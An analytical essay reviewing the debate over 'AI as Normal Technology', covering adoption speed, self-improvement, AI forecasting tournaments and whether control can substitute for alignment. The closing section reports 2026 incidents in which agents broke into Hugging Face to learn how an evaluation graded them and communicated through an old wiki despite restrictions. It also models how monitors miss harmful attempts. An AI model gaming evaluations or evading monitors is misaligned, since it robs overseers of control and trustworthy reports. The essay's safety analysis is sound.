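| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas; computing is expensive |
| Products | An AI code editor | Trials that compare people with and without the tool | Products are unreliable; much knowledge is unwritten |
| Early adoption | Individuals who make simple apps with AI | Surveys | People change their habits slowly; mistakes can be dangerous |
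| Adaptation | Extremely personalized software | Economic indicators | Organizations, laws and norms have to change |

Suppose, for illustration, that a new method takes 2 years to develop, good products take another 3, widespread use another 5 and reorganizing work another 15, for a total of 25 years. An AI that developed the method in a week would cut the total only to about 23 years, because the later stages would take as long as before. This is why Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument holds "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up".

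Narayanan and Kapoor draw much of their evidence on adoption from software that predicts what will happen to individual people. In earlier work, they listed about 50 uses of such software, such as predicting whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most used decades-old statistical techniques, and none used transformers, the design behind today's language models. They think safety is a major reason, since it is hard to foresee how a complicated model will behave in use. For example, the health records company Epic had a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that looked accurate in internal tests. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

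Self-driving cars illustrate the limit on how fast products can be developed. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself, surpassed every human within hours. Cars learn through a similar loop, in which better software lets them drive in harder conditions and collect better data, but the process took more than two decades. It was slower because driving mistakes can injure people, so engineers have to keep each round of road testing small enough to be safe.

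Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish between having access to AI and using it heavily. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours and raised labor productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. The ratio of the two ranges implies that an hour of work with AI produced about a quarter more than an hour without it. Electricity likewise barely affected productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first power station, because factories gained little until their owners redesigned them around production lines.

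This is good evidence about useful applications in institutions that have reason to be careful, but weaker evidence about careless adopters or organizations built around AI from the start.

### Whether the boldest adopters set the pace

Alexander and his colleagues make this objection in the AI Futures Project reply. They think prediction tools were central to the AI debate in the 2010s but that the technology has since bypassed them. A hospital had to buy an expensive tool, connect it to its records and train its staff, while a doctor can just open ChatGPT. They cite a study in which 76% of doctors had used it for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. They also doubt that fear of errors holds people back. In 2025, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update and posted violent abuse for hours,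 yet millions of people kept asking it factual questions.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such numbers mix serious uses with trivial ones. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but this included transcribing dictation. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The 12% and 76% figures are too far apart to describe the same behavior, and the surveys probably asked different doctors different questions. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used its "thinking" models on a given day, almost a year after those models came out.

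Alexander and his colleagues reasonably reply that time spent using a technology is a poor measure of its importance. The average person spends a few minutes a week on Amazon, and an official could get a national tariff policy from a chatbot in a single session. They suspect this happened in April 2025, but the US government denied it. Both sides therefore interpret the same low number of hours as support for their own view. A better measure would be what share of important decisions people make with AI and how closely they check its advice, but neither side has these figures.

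Their more important argument is that the average adopter matters little. In *AI 2027* the main users of AI are the AI companies themselves, the government and the military. The companies are lightly regulated and skilled with AI, and they already use their newest models at work. In the invented 25-year example, a company that uses its own model for research skips nearly all of the final 20 years.

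The two sides also disagree about how much AI can learn without real-world practice. Alexander and his colleagues observe that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, some in 10 or 20 hours at the wheel. They conclude that self-driving cars took decades because AI needs far more examples than people do, and that its ability to learn from fewer examples could improve like any other skill. But teenagers have already spent some 16 years learning how objects and people move.

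Faster learning also wouldn't remove the need for testing. Suppose human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles. If a new car were just as dangerous, its chance of driving 300 million miles without a death would be e⁻³, or about 5%. A manufacturer therefore needs about 300 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that its car is safer than a human driver, however quickly the car learned to drive. It can collect those miles sooner by putting more cars on the road, but that exposes more people to a car nobody has shown to be safe. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor wherever someone requires proof of safety before wide use, but no such requirement stops a company from using an AI system for its own research.

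### First uses and last adopters

Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, put much the same objection to Narayanan directly in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation that the magazine Asterisk published in April 2025. They found that they were partly asking different questions. Narayanan was asking when AI will have transformed work throughout the economy, which depends on the slowest sectors, such as medicine and law. Cotra was asking where the first explosive consequences will appear. She was especially worried about illegitimate uses, because regulation and customers' preferences slow those down much less.

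Both can be right, because AI may take 30 years to transform hospitals and someone may do enormous damage with it in 3. Narayanan replied that the worst dangers, above all pandemics, exist without AI and that nobody knows how much AI adds to them. He also thought defenders were in a fairly good position in cybersecurity. These points concern how likely early disasters are, but they do not show that slow diffusion would prevent them.

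Cotra feared that companies would use their AI mainly to develop better AI and put little effort into products. The outside world would then see few effects until very capable systems arrived all at once. Narayanan thought this unlikely because he believes AI has to learn much of what it needs from real use. So far, companies have released chatbots that hundreds of millions of people use, and have also used AI in their own research.

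*A distillation of Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan* reports that their conversation was surprisingly hard to condense into separate claims, because Narayanan treats a claim as part of its context while the writer wanted statements that could stand alone. But the conversation advanced the argument more than most of the written exchanges did, because Cotra kept proposing observations that might change Narayanan's mind, and he kept saying whether they would.

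### Whether self-improvement is the crux

Alexander and his colleagues wrote in 2025 that AI would begin recursively improving itself within 2 to 10 years, and that the resulting systems would invalidate any calculation about what AI can't do. They called this their key disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor and were puzzled that "AI as Normal Technology" included only a few sentences about it. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that AI would probably take over AI research gradually, with no single moment at which self-improvement was "achieved".

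Alexander and his colleagues accept that there will be no sudden jump. They forecast a smooth curve that becomes extremely steep, and compare it to the face of Mount Everest, which is also continuous, though "you still wouldn't want to ski down it". The two sides therefore agree that progress will be gradual in this sense, and their argument should be about how steep the curve will be.

Narayanan and Kapoor replied in September 2025 that Alexander's response "mostly talks past us". They said that self-improvement is central to his view but would not change theirs, because the obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the AI and can't be removed by improving its design. Narayanan's usual example is medicine, where a clinical trial can require thousands of patients and the whole process can take 10 to 15 years.

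Some obstacles would slow AI more than others. A five-year follow-up of patients takes five years however intelligent the AI is, although better drug candidates would mean fewer failed trials. Clinical trials would not delay someone who wants to release a germ, however. Obstacles that consist of human decisions are weaker. Alexander and his colleagues expect very capable AI to help its owners persuade officials to relax regulations, which rich companies already do a good deal.

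Narayanan and Kapoor also write that many of the limits on AI's power "are (and should be)" external to it, which is both a prediction and a recommendation. If people have to choose to keep those limits, the prediction depends on governments and companies choosing well under the competitive pressure that Tegmark described to Griffiths, and that pressure becomes an objection to the prediction.

In a footnote to the September essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if self-improvement is achieved. The footnote makes self-improvement sound more like a crux than the main text does. But a strict crux would reverse their view, and self-improvement would only make them less sure of it, so it is at most a partial crux for them. Alexander's camp could have argued less about whether the self-improvement loop will happen and more about why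 external limits would fail to contain its results.

### What would count against the thesis

Interest in the essay surged in August 2025, after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor told these new readers that they might have misunderstood it. The essay predicts that AI's effects will be slow even if technical progress is rapid, so neither a weak model nor a breakthrough should count as evidence for or against it.

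This is consistent, but it protects the thesis from the evidence people see most often. They also call its core "almost tautological" and "a very weak claim": AI produces benefits and harms when people deploy it, and people can intervene along the way. Hardly anyone disputes this, and *AI 2027* is also a story about deployment, inside a company and then in a government. The dispute is over a stronger claim that does not follow from the weak one, that the stages after invention will take decades nearly everywhere that matters.

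Narayanan and Kapoor also say that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be wrong "wholesale" than slightly, because the parts of their worldview support each other. Yet they say in the same essay that their economic and safety arguments barely overlap, so a reader can accept one set and reject the other. If so, they could easily be right about one and wrong about the other, since AI might transform the economy slowly and still escape control, or transform it quickly and stay under control.

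The conversation with Cotra produced a more useful answer. Cotra proposed most of the observations below, Narayanan added the skill developed in a laboratory, and he agreed that all of them would move him:

- AI systems that learn from games or simulations and then succeed at open-ended real tasks.
- A real-world skill, such as driving, wedding planning or drafting a good legal complaint after talking to the client, that developers produce mostly in a laboratory.
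- An agent that can shop or plan a wedding reliably, even if it is too slow and expensive to sell.
- A general personal assistant, available in 2025 or 2026, that works well without special setup.
- AI companies that hand broad authority to their own systems, including the work of team leads, procurement and large sums of money.

He said the last of these would be "really strong evidence". The list makes the thesis testable, but it has few numbers, so two people could disagree about whether an assistant works "well".

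Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues report in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* that an AI agent built an iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store with only two errors, one of which a person had to fix. The agent came close to fully automating a task with real consequences, but one app is not enough to show that agents are reliable.

Other critics object to the word "normal". *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a forum post, calls the term odd for a future in which AI makes most of a company's big decisions. Narayanan himself told Cotra that the world is "definitely headed" toward companies whose human chief executives may have to defer to AI on strategy to stay competitive, though he expects the change to take decades. *AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that benchmarks can mislead and that diffusion is slow where safety matters, but asks whether AI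 might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "normal," and Narayanan and Kapoor have said that "AI as Technology" might have been a better title. Without that word, the two sides would still disagree about whether experience with electricity and the internet is a good guide to what governments should do. That experience is a better guide to how long factories take to reorganize than to what happens when a technology can make its own decisions.

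### Jobs and reliability in 2026

Narayanan defended the framework on July 9, 2026, in a keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Seoul. He now included the exception for recursive self-improvement in the thesis itself, whereas it had appeared only in a footnote in the September 2025 essay.

He presented new evidence for a gap between what agents can do and what they can do dependably. His group had tested models from three leading companies, released over about two years, on about a dozen measures, such as whether an agent succeeds every time, copes with small changes and detects its own failures. Accuracy had risen sharply, but reliability had risen by only 5 to 10 percentage points. Ordinary benchmarks do not show whether an agent that scores 70% always succeeds at the same seven tasks out of ten or fails at random on three attempts in ten, whatever the task.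 In the first case, a company can safely give it those seven tasks. In the second, someone has to check everything it does.

Narayanan used software engineering to explain why faster work need not eliminate jobs. He divides it into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering the result, which includes testing, maintenance and taking responsibility for it. Writing code was perhaps a third of the work. If AI makes that third a hundred times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

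1 / (2/3 + 1/300) ≈ 1.49,

or about 50%. Cheaper software also increases demand for software. He cites radiology, where Hinton predicted ten years ago that AI would make human specialists unnecessary within five years. Employment has grown instead.

The translator example is weaker. In the keynote he said translators' employment had stayed more or less stable even though AI had nearly matched them almost a decade ago. The April 2025 essay had listed translators among the few occupations with "substantial job losses". Both statements might be true of different countries or kinds of translation, but he would need to explain the difference before using translators as a clear case of stability.

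Some companies have blamed AI for layoffs of software engineers. Narayanan says that in every case he and his colleagues examined, the company was under financial pressure and found AI a more convenient explanation. This is a reason to doubt the companies' explanation, but it doesn't show that AI played no part.

The growth in ChatGPT's users fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account less well. In 2025 they observed that, after its explosive start, ChatGPT had taken a year to grow from 100 million to 200 million users, and they concluded that the curve had flattened. But in October 2025 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. Narayanan and Kapoor can still say that the number of users is a poor measure of how deeply people use AI, but they had used the slower growth as evidence, so the faster growth should count as well.

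### Whether agents can do AI research

The labor data mostly concern the last two stages of the chain. They provide little evidence about Alexander's main claim, that AI research itself will speed up and that the laboratories will use the results at once. Evaluating that claim requires looking at how much AI research AI systems can do.

Narayanan complained in the keynote that people use "recursive self-improvement" for very different achievements. At one extreme, a language model suggests small changes to its successor's design and a program keeps the ones that work. He called this "glorified hyperparameter search" (hyperparameter search is the automatic tuning of a model's settings). At the other extreme, AI replaces the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers. He expects near-term systems to improve what a computer can easily check, such as speed and efficiency, and to struggle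 with judgment and creativity, for which nobody has a good test.

He also said that language models seemed nowhere close to the "Eureka moments" of great human discoveries. He allowed for a few counterexamples in narrow areas of mathematics, where others can check a proof line by line. But checkable problems can also require ingenuity, and AI had achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. AI may therefore advance further than he expects by succeeding at verifiable tasks.

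Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tried to test the harder kind of work. They found two groups of researchers who had each finished a paper for NeurIPS but not yet published it. They gave each paper's main question to a leading AI agent, along with six days and thousands of dollars for computing and model use. Each group then reviewed what the agents had written on its question. In this design, which Kirgis and colleagues call a "shadow evaluation", the agents could not look up the answer online, and the reviewers had spent months on the same question.

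The agents did all of the engineering without human help, but they made no substantial progress on either question. The authors rejected both papers. Kirgis and his colleagues spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs, and *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes what went wrong. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, then dropped them after quick tests on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course. When an automatic review found a weakness, they added a caveat to the paper instead of trying to fix the problem. Both agents stopped with hours left and more than half of their model budget unspent, although their instructions encouraged them to use it.

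Two failures are weak evidence about how often agents would succeed, because an agent that could answer half of all such questions would still fail twice in a row a quarter of the time. The reviewers also knew an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge these problems and add that the senior researchers on the project are known for their doubts about self-improvement. They recruited collaborators who don't share those doubts, some of whom disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or became stuck on an early idea. A commenter pointed out that the experiment tested a model together with the software that organized its work, so better software might fix the agents' poor use of time and money.

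The logs are more convincing than the verdicts because they show how the agents failed. An agent that abandons a good idea after a bad test has a specific fault that developers can train against.

Agents do better at research whose results a computer can check. Kirgis and colleagues note that many evaluations over the previous year found progress on such tasks, and that companies already use agents productively to make their AI systems more efficient. They expect fast progress of this kind to continue, but they don't expect it to lead to broad self-improvement by itself.

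These successes are compatible with the failures in the shadow evaluations. The person who sets a checkable task has already decided what counts as success, but an agent given an open-ended question has to make more of that decision itself. Nobody yet knows how far AI can advance through checkable tasks alone, which Kirgis and colleagues name as the first thing to find out.

Kirgis and colleagues use Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, to explain why partial automation may not produce an explosion. If AI speeds up a share *f* of the work by a factor *s* and leaves the rest alone, the whole speeds up by a factor of

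1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

If AI does the automated part of AI research 100 times faster (*s* = 100), automating half of the research makes the whole about 2 times faster, automating 90% makes it 9 times faster, and automating 99% makes it 50 times faster. METR found that Anthropic's models have lately improved almost twice as fast, which is about what one would expect if AI had taken over half of the research.

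The formula supports both sides. AI cannot much more than double the speed of research while people still do half the work. But most of the acceleration comes at the end, when AI takes over the last tenth, so a modest effect today is poor evidence that the effect will stay modest. The formula also assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work. If experiments become a hundred times easier to run, researchers may run many more and rely less on judgment about which to try. Computing power would then become the main limit, and Kirgis and colleagues list it among the bottlenecks that could remain.

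AI companies are partway to meeting the test that Cotra proposed and Narayanan accepted. They use agents in their own research, but the agents in the shadow evaluations lacked the judgment to pursue an open question, let alone run a team. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the evaluations regularly and want people who disagree with them to join the core team. If agents begin to pass, Narayanan and Kapoor will have to base their argument on the limits outside the laboratory.

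## Whether superintelligence is a coherent idea, and whether control would be enough

Narayanan and Kapoor's economic and safety arguments both rest on the premise that superintelligence is either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. They add that people can control advanced AI without aligning it, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". If both claims are true, much alignment research prepares for a system that nobody will build.

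### Tree shrews and jumbo jets

People who expect superintelligence often picture species along a line, with humans well above other animals and a future machine far above humans. Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody has defined intelligence well enough to compare species, let alone rank them all on one scale. They also think power, the ability to change one's environment, is the right thing to measure instead of intelligence. People have gained most of their power through tools and knowledge. They have much the same brains as people 20,000 years ago, but they can do vastly more. Narayanan and Kapoor count AI among those tools, so they expect better AI to make people more capable too.

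Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project answer with a joke from a 2017 paper, in which Garfinkel and others "prove" that no machine can be larger than a person. It is unclear, for example, whether a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a human, or whether a hot-air balloon has negative size if size means weight. Yet anyone can see that a jumbo jet is larger than a person, and Alexander and his colleagues think the same is true of intelligence. They argue that there may be no answer to whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but that Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew, and that nobody who ignores this difference can predict much about Mozart or the shrew.

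The joke works because a comparison doesn't always require a single scale. Suppose a machine scores 9 in research, 8 in planning and 9 in persuasion, while the best human team scores 6, 7 and 5. If the three skills have weights *a*, *b* and *c*, the machine's lead is

3*a* + *b* + 4*c*

This is positive for any positive weights, so nobody has to agree on them. The weights matter only when each side is better at something, as with the snake or today's uneven AI systems. Superintelligence is therefore a coherent idea, but a coherent idea can still be physically impossible, like a bird the size of a jumbo jet that can fly.

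Mozart is a less convincing example, because Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that he owed much of his ability to teachers, instruments and written music. Still, a tree shrew with the same teachers would never have composed anything. Tools add to an ability that already exists, and a machine that used them better than people do would gain more from them.

### What remains without the word "intelligence"

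By Chalmers's test for verbal disputes, this dispute is partly verbal, but a substantial disagreement remains. If both sides replace "intelligence" with "ability to win at these tasks", they no longer have to compare species, and the objection about a single scale disappears. They can still disagree about whether an AI could beat the best human teams by a wide margin at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy and persuasion. Alexander thinks it could, while Narayanan and Kapoor think few real-world tasks leave that much room for improvement.

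"Power" is ambiguous in a similar way. It can mean what an AI system could do with the money, access and authority people give it, or what it could obtain without their permission. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a future in which people and organizations keep control, which fits the first meaning. Risk proponents worry mainly about the second.

The phrase "human ability" causes more trouble. If it includes everything people can do with the help of AI, no AI can ever surpass it, because a person can always copy the AI's answer. Someone who repeats a chess program's moves plays as well as the program but contributes nothing. On that reading, the claim that AI will not surpass humans is true by definition, so it offers no reassurance. Narayanan and Kapoor avoid this problem in their predictions, where the humans have only "simple automated tools", but they come close to it when they reply to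 Alexander that advances in AI may improve both sides of the comparison.

Political use has since made the vocabulary worse. Sinha (2026) recounts in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* that President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that people should call frontier AI "super intelligence". In that sense, superintelligence already exists. Sinha argues that the language people use about AI misdirects public concern, and both camps would lose little by arguing about particular tasks instead.

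### What the forecasting prediction means

Narayanan and Kapoor named two such tasks in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay: forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, and persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at either task, particularly teams with simple tools. They wrote that human performance in both areas is already close to the "irreducible error", the error that remains because the events are partly random.

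Forecasters often measure error with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability they gave and the result, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. If the best estimate anyone could make from the available information is *p*, and a forecaster says *q*, the forecaster's expected score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

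The first term is the irreducible error and the second is the forecaster's own mistake. Suppose a candidate has a 70% chance of winning and a forecaster says 60%. The expected score is 0.21 + 0.01 = 0.22, so nearly all the error is irreducible. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that the second term is small for good human teams. They think chess is different because a computer gains a decisive advantage there from enormous amounts of calculation, whereas in forecasting, experts with simple tools can already get close to the irreducible error.

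However, the first term depends on what forecasters know. Suppose better polls show that half of the candidates in that position have a 90% chance and the other half have a 50% chance. The irreducible error falls from 0.21 to an average of 0.17. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, and say they never meant that the irreducible error is fixed for all time. But an AI that can read far more than any team might find useful information the team misses. If "available information" means everything that is publicly available, the team may be further from the limit than it seems.

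Alexander and his colleagues find no reason to put the limit at the human level. They write that an observer in 1980 would have thought professional pundits were as good as forecasters could get. The psychologist Philip Tetlock then identified superforecasters, a small group of people who did much better, and methods for combining many forecasts later improved on individual superforecasters. Alexander and his colleagues compare assuming that progress stops here to watching the fastest human run at 25 miles an hour and concluding that nothing can go faster. This history is good evidence against treating any current record as final, but it doesn't show how much more improvement is possible.

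### How AI forecasters did in 2026

Alexander returned to the prediction in July 2026, in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. He wrote that he had thought about it longer than about any of Narayanan and Kapoor's other predictions without finding "any decisive refutation", and he called it "a great test case". If AI levels off at the level of the best humans, he would take seriously the idea that other skills, such as persuasion and research, level off there too, at least for a while. If it goes far beyond them, he thinks people should expect the same in other skills. He expected a good indication within a year and a decisive answer within two.

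The closest match to the terms of the prediction is a series of tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus, whose latest results Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on December 1. Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus calls Pros, compete as a team against a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs, or bots. The score for each question is

100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ Pros' probability)

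where both probabilities are for the outcome that actually occurred. A negative average means that the Pros did better. The last column of the table converts the averages into something easier to picture, the probability the bots would typically give to the actual outcome when the Pros gave it 50%.

| Round | Bots' average score | Statistically significant lead for the Pros? | Bots' probability when the Pros say 50% |
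|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes | 44.7% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No | 45.7% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes | 41.9% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | Yes | 40.9% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No | 49.4% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No | 49.9% |

The Pros' lead last summer was so small that chance could easily explain it (*p* = 0.935). They did better as individuals, with four of the ten beating every bot, but they took only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. In the Metaculus Cup, a separate and more open contest, humans took the first two places in spring 2026 and a bot came third. De Neufville (2026) reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that on August 20 bots held five of the top ten places in the summer contest, including first. De Neufville, who works with a company that makes such bots, had written a year earlier that language models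 could not compete with the best human forecasters, but now thinks they are close.

A second test gives a similar result on weaker evidence. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. The best of them, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets. But failing to find a difference does not show that there is none, and the *p*-values of 0.14 to 0.16 for the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind leave a fair amount of room for one.

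The superforecasters in that comparison also made their predictions in 2024, and the institute uses statistics to estimate how they would do on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* complains that the AI systems keep improving while the human forecasts stay fixed. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' services, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned a new human round for the fall. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the questions with known answers are mostly short-term and lean toward those built from data series, where computers have an advantage.

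The market questions have a different problem, which is that forecasters see the current market price before they answer. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined 527 human and AI forecasters on the benchmark and found none that demonstrably beat the price after correcting for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Two forecasters who both stay near the market price will get similar scores even if one is much better at thinking through a question alone.

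None of these results refutes Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained teams, since a tie is consistent with it. The Metaculus Pros are a strong comparison group because they could see and discuss one another's forecasts in the spring round, but the questions covered economics, technology and sport as well as geopolitics. The speed of change is harder for Narayanan and Kapoor to dismiss, because the Pros' lead was largest in the months just after the essay came out and had almost disappeared a year later.

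Both sides would expect a tie at some point, so this one doesn't favor either. If the bots gain a lead as large as the Pros had in 2025, the prediction will have failed by any reasonable meaning of "meaningfully". If the two stay level for several years while the underlying models improve, the prediction will look very good. Others have tested the claim with a lower bar for AI. *AI and Its Consequences* gave a 60% chance that by the end of November 2026 AI would meaningfully outperform *most* trained humans working without AI. A bot could do that and still lose to the best teams, so that result would not have shown Narayanan and Kapoor to be wrong.

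### How much a tie would settle

Alexander's later *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* concludes that forecasting could still improve by ordinary amounts, but that nobody should expect miracles. On Metaculus, the Pros' Brier score is about 0.13 better than a simple baseline. If that baseline is always saying 50%, which scores 0.25, the Pros score about 0.12, and even a perfect forecaster could beat them by only about 0.12. Part of that remaining error must be irreducible, but nobody knows how much.

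*Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* objects that Alexander extrapolates too readily, and that he would concede too much to Narayanan and Kapoor if AI's forecasting skill did level off. The second objection is correct, because different skills have different limits. Nobody can predict a fair coin toss, but this doesn't limit how good a machine can become at writing software. AI has already solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for generations, so at least one demanding field outside games had a lot of room above the human level.

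An AI can also be more powerful than people without being more skilled. One of the AI forecasters Alexander tried took five minutes and $8 to answer a question about the common cold, and its estimate of 7% fell within the 5–10% range a human superforecaster gave. The founder of another company told him that its AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. Alexander attributes such profits partly to speed and diligence, since a program can search hundreds of markets a week for mistakes. By Narayanan and Kapoor's own standard, power over the environment, a cheap system that only equals the best humans could matter more than an expensive one that slightly beats them.

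The tournaments also hardly cover some kinds of questions. In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI now equals or beats top humans on traditional questions, but that researchers still need to learn how well it handles conditional ones, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. An agent that chooses among plans has to answer such questions constantly, because it needs to know what would happen if it acted. Alexander was also unwilling to trust AI forecasts on unusual questions. When two AIs put the chance of a US–China treaty to slow down AI at 1% and 2.2%, he decided that the question was outside the range they are good at, and admitted that this was "a bad look".

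The persuasion prediction is harder to test. It compares AI with trained persuaders at getting people to act against their own interest, so an experiment would not test it if the chatbot only changed people's political opinions or only outperformed ordinary volunteers at persuasion. A fair test might pay people for correct quiz answers and have a chatbot and an experienced salesperson each try to talk them into wrong ones. But no ethics board would let researchers put someone's life savings at stake, so even from a clear result, researchers would learn little about the cases people fear most.

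Alexander and his colleagues answer this prediction only by analogy. They write that a person who had never left a small village could not have imagined anyone as charismatic as Steve Jobs or Ronald Reagan. That is a reason not to assume that the best persuader one has met is the best possible, but Jobs and Reagan were human, so they are not evidence that a machine could do better. Even if the prediction is true, it could matter less than it seems. If a human con artist and a chatbot each succeed with one target in a thousand, but the chatbot writes to a thousand times as many people, it will find a thousand times as many victims.

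### Whether Alexander "talks past" the essay

Narayanan and Kapoor say the passage on forecasting best illustrates how Alexander's reply "mostly talks past us". They write that they read the passage several times and still could not tell where they agreed and disagreed with him.

Alexander and his colleagues finish by arguing that evolution is unlikely to have brought people to the highest possible level of forecasting, because people evolved on the African savanna, where nothing selected for accurate forecasts. This is a mistaken objection, because Narayanan and Kapoor never said that evolution had done so. Their essay has a section titled "Human Ability Is Not Constrained by Biology", and it compares AI with modern teams who have training, data and software.

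But Narayanan and Kapoor misread the reply too. They say that it "focuses on human biological limits", but most of it is about how new methods and tools made people better at forecasting. It even credits them with recognizing that teams with simple tools were the best forecasters of the day. They answer a version of the argument that makes Alexander look foolish, and ask whether he thinks they believe a savanna-dweller could travel through time and predict elections, which a more patient reading of the preceding paragraphs would have answered.

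Elsewhere Alexander understood the essay well. In one heading, he attributes to Narayanan and Kapoor the view that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible". They call it "incoherent or impossible depending on how it is defined" in the same article where they complain of being misunderstood. Alexander's reply gets this point right but goes wrong over biology, so "mostly" is too strong.

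Narayanan and Kapoor blame the failure on a clash of worldviews, by which they mean bundles of assumptions, vocabulary and ways of reading evidence that support one another. They are partly right. Alexander's side keeps asking them what the world will look like in 2035 or 2045, and they don't think anyone can usefully answer that. A person who expects slow and unpredictable social change has good reason to refuse to write a detailed scenario.

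The explanation doesn't fit the forecasting dispute, though. A few sentences would have cleared it up: irreducible error depends on the information available, the humans may use tools, and the question is whether heavy computation gives AI a large advantage over them. Narayanan and Kapoor made most of these points in their answer. Ten months later Alexander, who still holds the worldview they find so hard to engage with, treated their prediction as a fair test and said what he would conclude from either result.

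Appealing to a difference in worldviews can also become an excuse for not answering objections. Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer Alexander point by point because they expected to talk past him in turn, so his better objections went unanswered. The critical post *AI is Not Normal Technology* complains that their essay sets out the goal of "stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition" and then defends propositions anyway. The complaint is fair, since a claim about what AI can do is true or false whatever the worldview of the person making it. On forecasting, however, Narayanan and Kapoor did make a prediction that could be refuted, and few people on either side have made one that others can test so directly.

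### Control without alignment

The claim about control is harder to test. Narayanan and Kapoor use the term broadly, to include not only sealing an AI off or having a person approve everything it does, but also auditing how well a system does its job before and during use, and monitoring that alerts people when it behaves unexpectedly. Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI to make up a growing share of people's work.

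They don't oppose alignment. They say it has made language models less harmful and deters casual misuse, but they would not rely on it. Their main example is phishing, the use of fake messages to steal passwords. A model often can't tell whether a message it is writing is fraudulent unless it knows a lot about the user, and giving it that information creates new security risks. Email filters and browser warnings can stop the message whoever wrote it. This is a good argument about misuse, in which the AI does what a criminal wants. It is weaker for an AI that is working against the people in charge of it, because such a system might also be running the filter.

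Alexander and his colleagues agree that control is valuable while AI is still near the human level. In *AI 2027*, humanity muddles through partly because a mediocre control system gives it more time. They doubt that control will be enough later, because ordinary computer security relies on assumptions that they think won't hold for superhuman AI. A company can assume that its spam filter isn't plotting against it and that attackers won't devote a government's resources to one target. Spy agencies can't assume either, so besides protecting their computers they investigate whether their employees are loyal. Alexander and his colleagues think that people who build superhuman AI will be in the same position.

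A rough calculation shows what each side has right. Suppose a monitor misses 1% of an AI system's harmful attempts. If the operators ignore its alarms and the system makes 300 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If they shut the system down at the first alarm, it succeeds only if its first attempt goes unnoticed, and the chance falls to 1%. So a decent monitor and alert operators can achieve a great deal without alignment. But if a more capable system gets half of its attempts past the monitor, even perfectly alert operators will fail half the time. Alignment then matters much more, because it determines whether the system makes harmful attempts at all.

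Whether control is enough therefore depends on the earlier dispute about superintelligence. If AI never gets far ahead of people with good tools, monitors can probably keep up, and Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence is reasonable. That confidence loses its main support if AI does get far ahead. Their argument about control assumes there will be no superintelligence, so it isn't independent evidence that superintelligence would be safe.

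The incidents of 2026 tested control on systems well short of superintelligence. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) offers a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. Kapoor and Narayanan write that hundreds of agents took part in the Hugging Face break-in to find out how an evaluation was grading them, and that agents used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions. They write that safety researchers mostly saw a crisis of alignment that will get worse as agents learn to reason covertly. Covert reasoning would also make control harder, because a monitor that can't follow an agent's reasoning has less to go on.

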